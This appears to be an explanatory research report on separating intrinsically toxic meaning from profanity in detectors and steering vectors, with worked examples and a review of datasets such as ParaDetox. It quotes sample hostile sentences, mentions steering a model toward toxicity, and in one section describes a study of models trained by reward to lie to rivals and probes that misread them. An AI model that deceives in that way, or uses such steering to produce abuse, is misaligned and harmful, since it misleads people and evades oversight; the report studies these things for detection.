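# Intrinsic toxicity test cases: telling toxic meaning from profanity and other surface features

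## Toxic meaning, profanity and the difference between them

A text is intrinsically toxic when its meaning is hostile, so that removing the rude words does not make it harmless. Researchers use such texts to test software that detects toxic language and methods that keep language models (the programs behind chatbots) from producing it. Swearing and hostility often occur together, so software that has learned only to spot swear words can appear to detect hostility when tested on ordinary data. But either can occur without the other, as four invented sentences show.

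| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Profane | "People like you are too damn stupid to have a say in this." | "Damn, you people have some bloody good ideas!" |
| Clean-worded | "People like you should not have a say in this." | "People like you should have more of a say in this." |

A filter that only searches for swear words would flag both sentences in the top row, correctly for the insult and wrongly for the compliment. It would also miss the hostile sentence that has no swearing. The compliment is an example of harmless profanity, meaning swearing that attacks nobody. The two sentences without swearing share a subject and nearly all their words, so the friendly one is a matched control for the hostile one. A detector that tells them apart is unlikely to be relying on topic or rude words.

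### Definitions of toxicity

Researchers most often borrow their definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has offered the Perspective API, a free service for scoring comments, since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applied this definition to text generated by language models, and the survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) still uses it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. The API's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

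The sweary compliment in the table is not toxic by Jigsaw's definition, because nobody is likely to leave a discussion over it. Jigsaw also scores profanity as a separate attribute, alongside insult and threat. According to Surge AI, a data-labeling company, Jigsaw instructs annotators not to count swearing used in a positive way as toxic.

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but Hartmann and colleagues report that annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. An annotator who found a swear word rude could therefore mark a comment as toxic without expecting it to drive anyone away. Jigsaw never explained how profanity, insult and the other attributes relate to overall toxicity. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing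 toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

Other definitions count swearing itself as toxic. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) define toxic language as text with vulgar or profane content, "regardless of whether it directly targets or insults individuals or groups". In their example, someone uses a swear word in an enthusiastic remark about a film. They call the remark toxic but acknowledge that it carries no hateful intent. Taken literally, their definition also excludes the hostile sentence in the table that contains no vulgar words. Their definition and Jigsaw's therefore disagree on exactly the two cells where a sentence is profane or hostile but not both.

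*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 14,100 English tweets in which the label "offensive" covers any profanity and any targeted offence, veiled or direct. A second label separates insults and threats from "untargeted" swearing, such as a tweet in which the writer curses a bad experience and celebrates being free of it. Anyone using the data can therefore decide whether swearing alone should count as offensive. Of the 4,640 offensive tweets, 551 (about 12 per cent) are untargeted. This share is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because the researchers searched for keywords that tend to bring up offensive posts.

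*CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on making language models less toxic, takes the opposite approach. Its instructions to the automatic judge list profanity only when it is "combined with direct attack intent". Commercial rules also tend to treat profanity separately from toxic meaning. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has one category for rude or disrespectful content and another for obscene language, and Adobe has one policy for the mere use of profanity and others for attacks on people. A detector that flags the sweary compliment is therefore wrong under *CircuitSteer*'s definition but right under that of El Attar and colleagues, so an error rate on harmless profanity means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

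### The removal test

We can test whether a text is intrinsically toxic by deleting its rude words, or replacing them with the mildest words of the same meaning where deletion would break the sentence, and checking whether the hostility remains. "Who the hell left this door open?" becomes "Who left this door open?", an ordinary question, so whatever hostility it had was in the wording. "People like you are too damn stupid to have a say in this" becomes "People like you are not clever enough to have a say in this". The contempt and the demand to exclude someone remain, which shows that a text can be both full of swearing and intrinsically toxic.

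*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), which describes an automatic rewriting system, contains a real example of each outcome. Given the phrase "right now" with an expletive in the middle, the system deleted the expletive and left nothing objectionable. In another message, the sender would stop only if the recipient described her breasts. The system replaced a crude word with the ordinary one, but the message was still harassment. The paper instead recommends a rewrite that asks the recipient to talk about herself, which is milder because it changes the request itself.

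Slurs are harder to classify because a slur both names a group and expresses contempt for it. The data that El Attar and colleagues use include a German sentence that uses a racial slur to say that no such person is in sight. The neutral version replaces the slur with "black person". The rewritten sentence could be a complaint about exclusion or an expression of relief, so whether it is still hostile depends on who is writing and why. Another of their examples insults someone and then asks them how a ban is working out. Their method removes the insult and presents the question as the detoxified result, though many readers would still take it as a taunt.

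The test therefore depends on a reader's judgement, and readers differ. Welbl and colleagues found that ambiguity often arose with sarcasm, news-style text about violence, and passages that quote toxic language to disagree with it. Short texts taken out of a conversation are even harder to judge, because the reader can't see the relationship between speaker and target. For a test case, it is safer to choose a sentence whose hostility hardly depends on context, and to have several people read it.

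### Intrinsic and implicit toxicity

Much of the literature sorts abuse by whether it is explicit or implicit. Waseem and colleagues proposed this division in *Understanding Abuse* (2017), which describes implicit abuse as language that "does not immediately imply or denote abuse". Such language uses stereotype, irony or insinuation, and readers often need context to recognise it. The division concerns how openly a writer expresses hostility, whereas intrinsic toxicity concerns whether the hostility is in the meaning or the surface wording.

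Intrinsic toxicity is not the same as implicit toxicity. "I will be waiting outside your house tonight, and you will regret this" has no rude word to remove, so it is intrinsically toxic, but the threat is direct. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) classifies the insult "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as explicit, and a remark that someone of the listener's background must find a task challenging as implicit. Neither contains profanity, and both would still be hostile after the removal test.

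Researchers use "implicit" inconsistently, however. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey, counts threats as explicit abuse, along with expletives and derogatory words. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), another survey, ties explicit abuse to obscene expressions and slurs, and lists a lack of explicit profanity as one thing that can make abuse implicit. A threat made in clean language does not clearly fit either category under that account. The 2025 rewriting paper goes further and classes an obscene insult against a whole nationality as implicit toxicity because it rests on a stereotype.

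Abuse can also be classified by whether a reader needs background knowledge to recognise it. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), researchers hand-labelled abusive posts from two collections about Covid-19. They called a post explicit if it contained profanity, insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. By this rule, 85 per cent of the abusive posts in one collection were explicit, compared with 8 per cent of those checked in the other. Datasets on the same subject can therefore contain different kinds of abuse, and a detector's score on one may not carry over to another.

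Implicit hostility can also depend on a single word. One of the posts in that study insists on naming the virus after a Chinese city, and little hostility remains if the medical name is used instead. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan et al., 2022) describes a comparable case, a sentence with a racist allusion to slavery and cotton picking. The paper's rewriting method identified "cotton" as the toxic word and masked it, while two older methods failed to rewrite the sentence. Neither word is rude, so a test that removes only profanity would leave both sentences hostile. A broader test that also replaced coded words might remove the hostility. Such sentences are weak test cases for intrinsic toxicity, because a detector could catch them with a longer word list.

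### Related terms

The closest established idea to "intrinsic toxicity" is detoxifiability, which is whether a toxic text can be made harmless without losing its main meaning. "Intrinsic toxicity" is not a standard term, so searching for it will miss most of the relevant work. *DetoxLLM* (Khondaker et al., 2024) uses "non-detoxifiability" for cases where removing the toxicity would change the text's meaning, and its system warns the user about such texts.

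*To Paraphrase or Not* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this report's sense of intrinsic toxicity. It describes hate speech and threats whose toxic meaning is "intrinsically irreducible to harmless expressions". In the paper, a language model judges a comment non-detoxifiable if it meets any of three criteria: its intent is deeply malicious, removing the toxicity would also remove its core meaning, or it is spam or gibberish with no meaning worth preserving. Because of the third criterion, the category includes texts that may not be hostile at all.

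It also leaves out some texts that the removal test would catch. One comment in the paper says that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage does not require a Harvard diploma. The system classified this as mild discrimination and therefore detoxifiable. Its earlier rewrite, which still said that women overvalue such credentials, failed, and the successful one mentioned only "some individuals". The original contains no swear words, and softening single words would not remove its condescension towards women. It is therefore intrinsically toxic by the removal test but detoxifiable by the judgement of Ke and colleagues, because a free paraphrase may change much more than the rude words. A sentence about "some individuals" may not keep the main meaning of a sentence about girls.

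Two more labels overlap with intrinsic toxicity. People who rewrite toxic sentences for datasets have used "toxic content" as a reason for not rewriting a sentence. "Implicit hate" or "implicit hate speech" covers intrinsic toxicity that is expressed indirectly, usually only when it targets a group with a protected characteristic, such as a religion or an ethnicity.

### Classifiers, probes and steering vectors

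A surface cue is a feature of wording that often accompanies toxicity but does not itself make a text toxic. Swear words are surface cues, and so are the names of groups, because people who attack a group usually name it. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" received a toxic score. A shortcut is a rule based on such cues, which gives right answers on familiar data but fails when the cue and the meaning don't match. When Surge AI tested the Perspective API on a delighted post about a new album that contained two swear words, the post scored 0.93. Replacing one swear word and deleting the other lowered the score to 0.25, although the post was friendly in both versions.

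A toxicity classifier, such as the Perspective API, is a program that takes a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be toxic. The number estimates likelihood rather than severity, so a comment at 0.9 need not be worse than one at 0.7. Developers train the classifier on comments that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels. This training does not specify which features of the text the classifier should use. Whoever applies the classifier picks a threshold above which texts count as toxic.

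Other methods work inside a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state, which the next layer uses to compute its own numbers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way for the numbers to change together.

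A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of the text. The common linear kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in activation space along which the toxicity score rises. If a probe separates toxic from harmless texts, the activations contain some information that distinguishes the two sets. That information might be about hostility or about swearing, and the model may not use it when generating text.

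A steering vector is a direction that researchers add, subtract or remove to change what a model writes. *ConVAWG* (2026), a paper on generating artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, describes a common method. Researchers run the model on pairs of toxic and clean comments and, at a chosen layer, subtract the clean hidden state from the toxic one in each pair. They average these differences and scale the result to length one, which gives the vector v. While the model writes, they replace the hidden state h at every token position with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength of the steering.

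*ConVAWG* uses the vector to make a model more toxic on purpose, whereas detoxification subtracts it. *DAPI* (2025) subtracts a vector taken from a probe, and changes only the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. It keeps several probe vectors because a single one may work poorly for some kinds of toxicity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) likewise describes the usual toxic direction as derived from a contrast between toxic and non-toxic behaviour. Such a contrast picks up every consistent difference between the two sides, so if the toxic comments contain profanity and the non-toxic ones do not, the direction will partly represent profanity.

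## Why sentence pairs alone cannot show what a detector has learned

A toxic/neutral pair is a toxic sentence and a rewrite meant to keep its content without the toxicity. Researchers often fit detectors and steering vectors on such pairs because the two sentences should differ in little besides toxicity. But if most rewrites only delete swear words, a detector could score well on the pairs by learning to detect either profanity or toxicity.

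### What pairs hold fixed

If the toxic comments in a collection were mostly about politics and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a detector could separate them by topic. Rewriting each toxic comment as a harmless one prevents this by giving both sides the same topics. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard argument for this design. It pairs two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the answer letter that shows a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the other ending with the opposite letter. The paper argues that since nothing else varies, the difference in activations isolates the behaviour and cancels other variables.

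These tightly matched prompts also differ in their final letter, which is "A" in one and "B" in the other. The activations always separated by letter, so Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether they separated by behaviour. Separation by behaviour began about a third of the way through the model's layers.

Sentence pairs that differ by one word suit gender better than toxicity. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent to write 25 pairs that are identical except for the word that carries the concept, with gender as the example. Swapping "she" for "he" changes gender and little else, but toxicity often doesn't depend on a single word. Anyone who tries to make a toxic sentence harmless by changing one word will usually change a swear word or an insult, so these pairs will include few sentences whose hostility comes from the whole claim.

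Pairs can also differ in unintended ways. TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, has 817 questions, each with a true and a false answer that share vocabulary and sentence structure. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the true answers are longer and more hedged, and that a simple classifier used these differences to reach an AUROC of 0.731. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example (here a true answer, elsewhere a toxic text) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *ConVAWG* filters its toxic and clean comments by length and similarity, which should limit such differences. These filters don't remove differences in profanity, because deleting a swear word barely changes a comment's length or subject.

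### The difference-of-means vector

Let a_i be the activations for the toxic sentence in pair i, and b_i those for its rewrite. With N pairs, the averaged steering vector from the previous section, before scaling, is

v = (1/N) Σ (a_i − b_i).

Now suppose, as a simplification, that activations add up. Both sentences contain some shared content c_i, and the toxic one also contains d_i, which is everything the rewriter took out. Then a_i = c_i + d_i and b_i = c_i. The content cancels in every pair, whatever it was, which leaves

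v = (1/N) Σ d_i.

The vector v therefore represents the average change the rewriters made. If they removed both profanity and hostile meaning, v mixes the two, weighted by how much of each they removed on average.

Adding more pairs will not correct the mixture. Changes that vary randomly from pair to pair average out, which is why Panickssery and colleagues prefer hundreds of pairs to one, but a change that most rewriters make stays in the average however many pairs there are. Matching each toxic sentence with its own rewrite doesn't correct it either, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Shuffling the rewrites among the toxic sentences would give exactly the same v. Pairing helps this method only by giving both sides the same overall content.

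*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if every pair differs by the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly. Methods based on principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, often do not. The average difference would also recover the vector if it represented profanity. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which extracts directions from generated stories for 1,036 contrasts, treats a concept and its chosen opposite as one unit because the same concept paired with a different opposite can yield a different direction. "Toxic as opposed to politely reworded" and "toxic as opposed to friendly" may therefore be different directions.

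In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how far an unwanted feature can dominate such a vector. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural spread of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group of topics. Each vector ran from the average of all the concepts to the average of the target concept. The vectors from the skewed dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and following the prompt, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised it to 0.583, so the topic had caused the loss.

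### A worked example

Let u and w be perpendicular unit vectors, with u representing profanity and w representing hostile meaning, so a text can have either feature without the other. In 80 per cent of the pairs, the toxic sentence contains profanity but no hostile meaning, like "Who the hell left this door open?" from the previous section. In the other 20 per cent, it contains both. The neutral sentences contain neither.

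The average difference is

v = 0.8u + 0.2(u + w) = u + 0.2w.

We can use v as a detector by taking its numbers as the weights of a linear probe. Neutral sentences score 0. Toxic sentences with only profanity score 1 and those with both features score 1.2, so toxic sentences average 1.04. The natural threshold is halfway between the two averages, at 0.52. Every toxic sentence in the pairs scores above it and every neutral one scores below it, so the detector classifies all the pairs correctly.

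The detector misses hostile text with clean wording, which consists of w alone and scores 0.2, and flags harmless profanity, which consists of u alone and scores 1. It can't separate a friendly "damn" from the sentences in the 80 per cent because their activations are identical in this simplified model.

Logistic regression, which many probes use, can do even worse. It adjusts its weights until its predicted probabilities match the labels. When the two sides separate perfectly, as they do here, logistic regression without further constraints moves towards the direction with the widest gap between them. In the example that direction is u alone, so clean-worded hostility scores 0, the same as harmless text. Principal component analysis of the differences would find w, because the difference in profanity is the same in every pair, while the difference in hostile meaning varies. This works because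 of how the example is constructed. The greatest variation between real pairs could easily be length or topic.

Detoxification can use the same vector by removing the part of each activation that lies along v. This removes about 96 per cent (1/1.04) of the profanity component from a text with profanity alone, but only about 4 per cent (0.04/1.04) of the hostile component from a hostile text with clean wording.

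EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a proof that explains why this edit can still look complete. Any linear predictor that beats a constant guess on the labels must point at least partly along the difference of means. Removing v makes the two averages equal, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the edited pairs. Yet clean-worded hostility keeps about 96 per cent of its hostile component. The proof also shows that the difference of means is the best direction to push in when nobody knows exactly which related concept the model uses. But this guarantees only that the push moves that concept in the right direction. A push of length one along v changes the profanity component by 0.98 and the hostile component by 0.20.

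### Why the pairs cannot settle the question

Two labels can agree on every example used to fit a probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. A language model receives a secret bit (a 0 or a 1), which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either. When such probes were tested on rival trials, in models trained by reward to lie to rivals, their average AUROC for the truth was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, but they also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.

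In the worked example, "contains profanity" and "is the toxic side of the pair" are aliased in the same way. Holding back some pairs for testing doesn't help, because the two labels agree in those pairs too. Researchers have usually checked toxicity probes on held-out data. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, fitted a probe on Jigsaw's collection of 561,808 labelled comments and reports 94 per cent accuracy on a held-out part of it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports between 91 and 96 per cent for four models, also on held-out Jigsaw comments. These comments are not pairs, but a held-out part of any collection has the same associations between wording and label as the rest. These accuracies therefore don't show how far the probes rely on swearing.

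High accuracy does not show that a probe has learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes to an image-recognition network, one for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses. They then collected pictures without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly classified as horses, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. Averaged over all the objects, the second probes detected the real object with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the original probes. Much of the original probes' accuracy probably came from things that tend to appear with the object, such as a field behind a horse.

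Some choices researchers make when fitting toxicity vectors bring real data closer to the worked example. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) fits its vector on 2,000 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic and 2,000 that have none of Jigsaw's six toxicity labels, so that comments flagged only as obscene or insulting stay out of the non-toxic set. This gives a clean contrast, but it also removes much of the harmless profanity that could have helped the method distinguish swearing from toxicity. *LocUS* (2026) builds its vector from model outputs that a toxicity classifier has labelled. If that classifier relies on a shortcut, the labels will reflect that shortcut, and so will the vector.

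### Reporting each kind of text separately

An intrinsic test set, a set of intrinsically toxic texts held out from the pairs and used only for evaluation, can distinguish the two labels. It needs hostile texts without profanity, since a profanity detector would also give a high score to a hostile text full of swearing. Harmless profanity can distinguish them too, because a profanity detector would score it high and a toxicity detector would score it low. Real scores are noisier than those in the example, so suppose that each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The results for the four kinds of text in the previous section's table are then as follows.

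| Kind of text | Average score | Flagged without noise | Flagged with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profane and hostile | 1.2 | Yes | 91% |
| Profane and harmless | 1.0 | Yes | 83% |
| Clean-worded and hostile | 0.2 | No | 26% |
| Clean-worded and harmless | 0 | No | 15% |

The detector looks good on the pairs, with an AUROC of about 0.93, but the AUROC is only about 0.61 when it has to rank clean-worded hostile text above clean harmless text. It flags about 26 per cent of the clean-worded hostile texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the clean harmless ones. When harmless text with profanity replaces the clean harmless text, the AUROC falls to about 0.13, which means the detector usually ranks a friendly sentence with a swear word above a hostile sentence without one.

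A single overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. On a test set that is 40 per cent profane hostility, 50 per cent clean harmless text and 5 per cent each of the other two kinds, the detector's accuracy is about 81 per cent. With equal numbers of all four kinds, it is about 55 per cent. Both figures are correct, but each depends heavily on the mix the test's designer chose, so a report should give the result for each kind of text separately.

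Jayabahu's game is a real example of a misleading total. Two of the trained models gave rivals false answers on 46.5 and 53.5 per cent of trials, which looks like lying half the time. After splitting the trials by the true bit, Jayabahu found that each model gave rivals the same answer every time, and about half of those answers were false. He recommends splitting such rates by the true label.

### Matched controls

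A test set in which every text is toxic can measure only recall, and a detector that flags everything gets perfect recall. Tests of steering have the same weakness. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a toxicity test on 100 samples, all of which the Perspective API had scored above 0.5. Steering succeeds if the score falls below 0.5. A method could pass by replacing every output with the same bland sentence, so such tests should also measure what happens to harmless text.

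Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how much damage a narrow test can hide. They studied a small language model that had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "follows" every time, so it failed on every contradiction. They built a steering vector from the difference between successes and failures and applied it only to the kinds of problem that involve contradictions, where accuracy rose to 100 per cent. When they applied it to problems the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the steered model now answered "contradicts" when the statement did follow. The vector had captured the answer label rather than any ability to reason, because the successes and failures differed in that label.

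For a toxicity detector, the equivalent of the second set of problems is a set of matched controls, which are harmless texts that resemble the hostile cases in subject, length and vocabulary. If the hostile cases are about immigrants and the controls are about gardening, a detector can separate them by topic, and its AUROC will be too high. Using the same topic for both prevents this. Adding a few controls with harmless profanity tests whether the detector mistakes profanity for toxicity. Without matched controls, a detector that has learned to flag any mention of a group could get an excellent score on an intrinsic test set.

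### Thresholds, rankings and sample size

Recall depends on the threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks texts, so one can be high while the other is low. Suppose a detector gives every hostile text in a test set a score of 0.4 and every matched control 0.1. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.52 its recall is zero. Someone who reported only recall would conclude that the detector had learned nothing about hostile meaning, when the threshold is simply too high for these texts. Reporting only AUROC would leave out the fact that the detector, as configured, misses every hostile text.

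Lowering the threshold can also make a poor detector look better. In the noisy worked example, moving it from 0.52 to 0.1 raises recall on clean-worded hostility from 26 to 58 per cent, but it also raises false alarms on clean harmless text from 15 to 42 per cent. The AUROC stays at 0.61. A fair test fixes the threshold before anyone sees the results on the intrinsic test set, and reports recall and false alarms alongside AUROC.

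Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector catches 60 of 100 hostile texts, the standard error of its recall is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends about twice that on either side, so the true recall could plausibly be from 50 to 70 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Twenty sentences made by putting different names into one template provide much less evidence than twenty sentences written separately.

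Each kind of text needs its own result, and so its own adequate sample. If a test set of 100 texts is divided equally among the four kinds, there are only 25 of each, and the margin of error for 60 per cent recall is about 19 points. AUROC also needs a confidence interval. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, one method scored 0.535 on the 817 pairs of true and false answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.473 to 0.600. That interval includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the result is compatible with guessing even with that many pairs.

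### Other explanations for a failure

A detector that does well on the pairs and badly on the intrinsic test set may have learned to spot profanity, but it may also do badly because the intrinsic cases are longer, concern different subjects or come from a different source, such as a language model instead of a comment section. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes for harmful requests whose accuracy was above 98 per cent on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. The paper attributes this drop to the probes having learned superficial patterns. The drop shows that the probes do not transfer, but datasets differ in several ways at once, and the drop alone can't show which difference mattered.

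A model may also represent hostile meaning along more than one direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions separating true from false answers differ between kinds of task, so a probe that works on one task fails on another. If threats, stereotypes and expressions of contempt also use different directions, a detector fitted on contempt could miss threats even if it never relied on swearing. Researchers can check this by fitting and testing on each kind of hostility separately.

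The most direct check is to edit the test sentences one feature at a time. One version adds a harmless swear word to a matched control, and another makes the control hostile without adding profanity. Subject and source stay the same and length barely changes, so none of these can explain a large difference between the two effects. In the worked example, the swear word raises the score by 1 and the hostile meaning raises it by 0.2. A detector that relied on meaning would show the reverse. A second check uses profane hostile texts from the same source as the intrinsic cases. If the detector catches these at its usual rate, the source is probably not the problem.

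*Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a similar method that works inside a model. It splits a mixed difference into named directions, builds each from its own set of examples, and adds each one separately to the model's activations to see what changes. For toxicity, the profanity direction could come from harmless sentences with and without swearing, and the hostility direction from clean-worded hostile sentences and their matched controls. Projecting v onto both would show how much of each it contains, which in the worked example is 1 for profanity and 0.2 for hostility.

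To test whether the model's activations contain information that separates these hostile texts from their controls, researchers can fit a new probe on part of the intrinsic test set and its controls, then test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations contain that information, and the fault was in the original fitting data. Results from the two probes need to be reported separately, because refitting can itself change the result. When Jayabahu refitted a probe for each of 14 versions of a prompt, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials.

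## Toxic sentences that annotators could not rewrite

To collect toxic/neutral pairs, annotators rewrite each toxic sentence to make it harmless while keeping its meaning. They can't do this when the meaning itself is hostile, so intrinsically toxic sentences tend to be left out of the pairs. The sentences that nobody managed to rewrite are therefore an obvious place to look for an intrinsic test set.

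### How ParaDetox collected its pairs

ParaDetox is a collection of toxic English sentences paired with rewrites that crowd workers produced for small payments. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Jigsaw's comments, Reddit and Twitter, and gave every sentence to three workers. Each worker either rewrote the sentence to remove the offensive tone but keep the meaning, or pressed a button to say that they couldn't. In a second task, workers judged whether each rewrite meant the same as the original. Rewrites that passed went to a third task, where workers checked them for offence or swear words. Three to five people judged each rewrite in each check, and the researchers kept only verdicts with an estimated confidence above 90 per cent.

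A rewrite of an intrinsically toxic sentence should fail either the toxicity check or the meaning check. For "People like you should not have a say in this", the clean-worded hostile sentence from the first section, the rewrite "I would rather people like you stayed out of this" should fail the toxicity check because it keeps the meaning, while "Everyone should have a say in this" is harmless but should fail the meaning check. Logacheva and colleagues give two real examples, a question about whether someone is too dumb to work something out and a complaint that Wikipedia is nothing but a bunch of American racists. They preferred to leave such sentences out because rewriting them would substantially change their sense.

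Some hostile rewrites still passed the toxicity check, which covered offences and swear words and so could miss hostility in polite words. In one published pair, an order to delete a page and shut up became an order to delete it and "stay silent" in one of the accepted rewrites. The researchers checked the 671 test pairs by hand for such failures, but describe no similar check of the 11,939 training pairs.

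The payment rules may also have favoured small edits. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a "cannot rewrite" answer only if at least one other worker agreed. Deleting a swear word was probably the quickest safe way to get paid.

Before annotation, Logacheva and colleagues selected only sentences of 5 to 20 tokens that a toxicity classifier, trained on Jigsaw comments, had labelled toxic with a confidence above 0.8. If that classifier relied partly on rude words, it would have missed many hostile sentences with clean wording, and those sentences would be missing from both the pairs and the rejects.

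### What the surviving pairs contain

Workers produced at least one accepted rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences, or 60 per cent. The rate varied by source, as did the share of edits that deleted or replaced a common swear word.

| Source | Sentences with an accepted rewrite | Edits to common swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 3,054 of 7,000 (44%) | 3% |
| Twitter | 4,609 of 7,000 (66%) | 22% |
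| Reddit | 4,947 of 7,000 (71%) | 28% |

Of the three sources, Jigsaw's comments were the hardest to rewrite and had the fewest edits to swear words, as we would expect if swearing is easier to remove than hostile meaning. But three sources are too few to establish the pattern. The list of swear words was also short, so replacing "idiot" counted as another kind of edit.

Insults appear in both the pairs and the rejected sentences, and whether annotators could rewrite them seems to depend on the insult's role in the sentence. One pair changes "some idiots" who no longer believe in national sovereignty to "some people". The insult only labels the people the sentence is about, so a neutral noun can replace it and the claim remains. One rejected sentence calls a named person an idiot or a psychopath, or maybe both. That insult is the whole claim, so removing it would leave nothing to say. The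 pairs will therefore tend to include insults used as labels and leave out insults used as assertions.

Logacheva and colleagues also tested simple deletion. Six researchers judged several systems' rewrites of 200 test sentences. A baseline that only deleted rude words, including some insults, gave a non-toxic result 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a language model trained on the pairs. The trained model was much better overall, because deletion often left broken sentences or lost part of the meaning. But deletion was enough to remove the toxicity from most of these sentences, so a detector that had learned only to spot rude words could do well on ParaDetox, as in the worked example of the previous section.

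The two sides of each pair also differ in ways unrelated to toxicity. Many workers corrected spelling, punctuation and capital letters, and replaced colloquial phrases with more formal ones. Some replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. The average sentence length fell from 12.1 words to 10.4. A probe fitted on these pairs could pick up typos, informality, length or grim subject matter along with the swearing.

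Logacheva and colleagues also looked for toxic-neutral pairs in an existing collection of machine-made paraphrases, which need not be minimal edits. Workers approved 1,393 of 6,000 candidates, and only about 3 per cent of the edits in the approved pairs concerned common swear words. These pairs depend less on profanity than those from Reddit and Twitter. They still had to pass the meaning check, so sentences whose whole point is hostile should be just as rare among them.

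### How often deletion is enough

Deleting words played a much smaller part in a collection of 701 toxic social media posts and their rewrites in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, had two native speakers rewrite the posts with as few changes as possible, and a third review the results. Deleting the toxic word was enough for 60 posts (9 per cent). The annotators reworded 607 (87 per cent) and did both for 34 (5 per cent). They rated 43 per cent of the posts as only moderately toxic, mostly because the offence was implicit or indirect.

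The 607 posts were not necessarily all intrinsically toxic. The annotators recorded a post as reworded if they had reformulated any part of it, so swapping an insult for a neutral noun would count. The collection also can't show how many posts are impossible to rewrite, because all 701 have a rewrite that the reviewer accepted.

The automatic scores from the same study seem inconsistent with the annotators' choices. A classifier rated the outputs for these posts on non-toxicity, giving 0.800 to a baseline that deleted words on a list, 0.780 to DeepSeek V3.2, a large language model, and 0.933 to GPT-5 Chat. If deletion was enough for only 9 per cent of the posts, 0.800 looks too high. The annotators may have reworded many posts to fix the grammar when deletion would have removed the toxicity, or the classifier may have missed hostility that remained after the rude words were deleted. The scores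 are consistent with both explanations, and only human readers of the shortened posts could decide between them.

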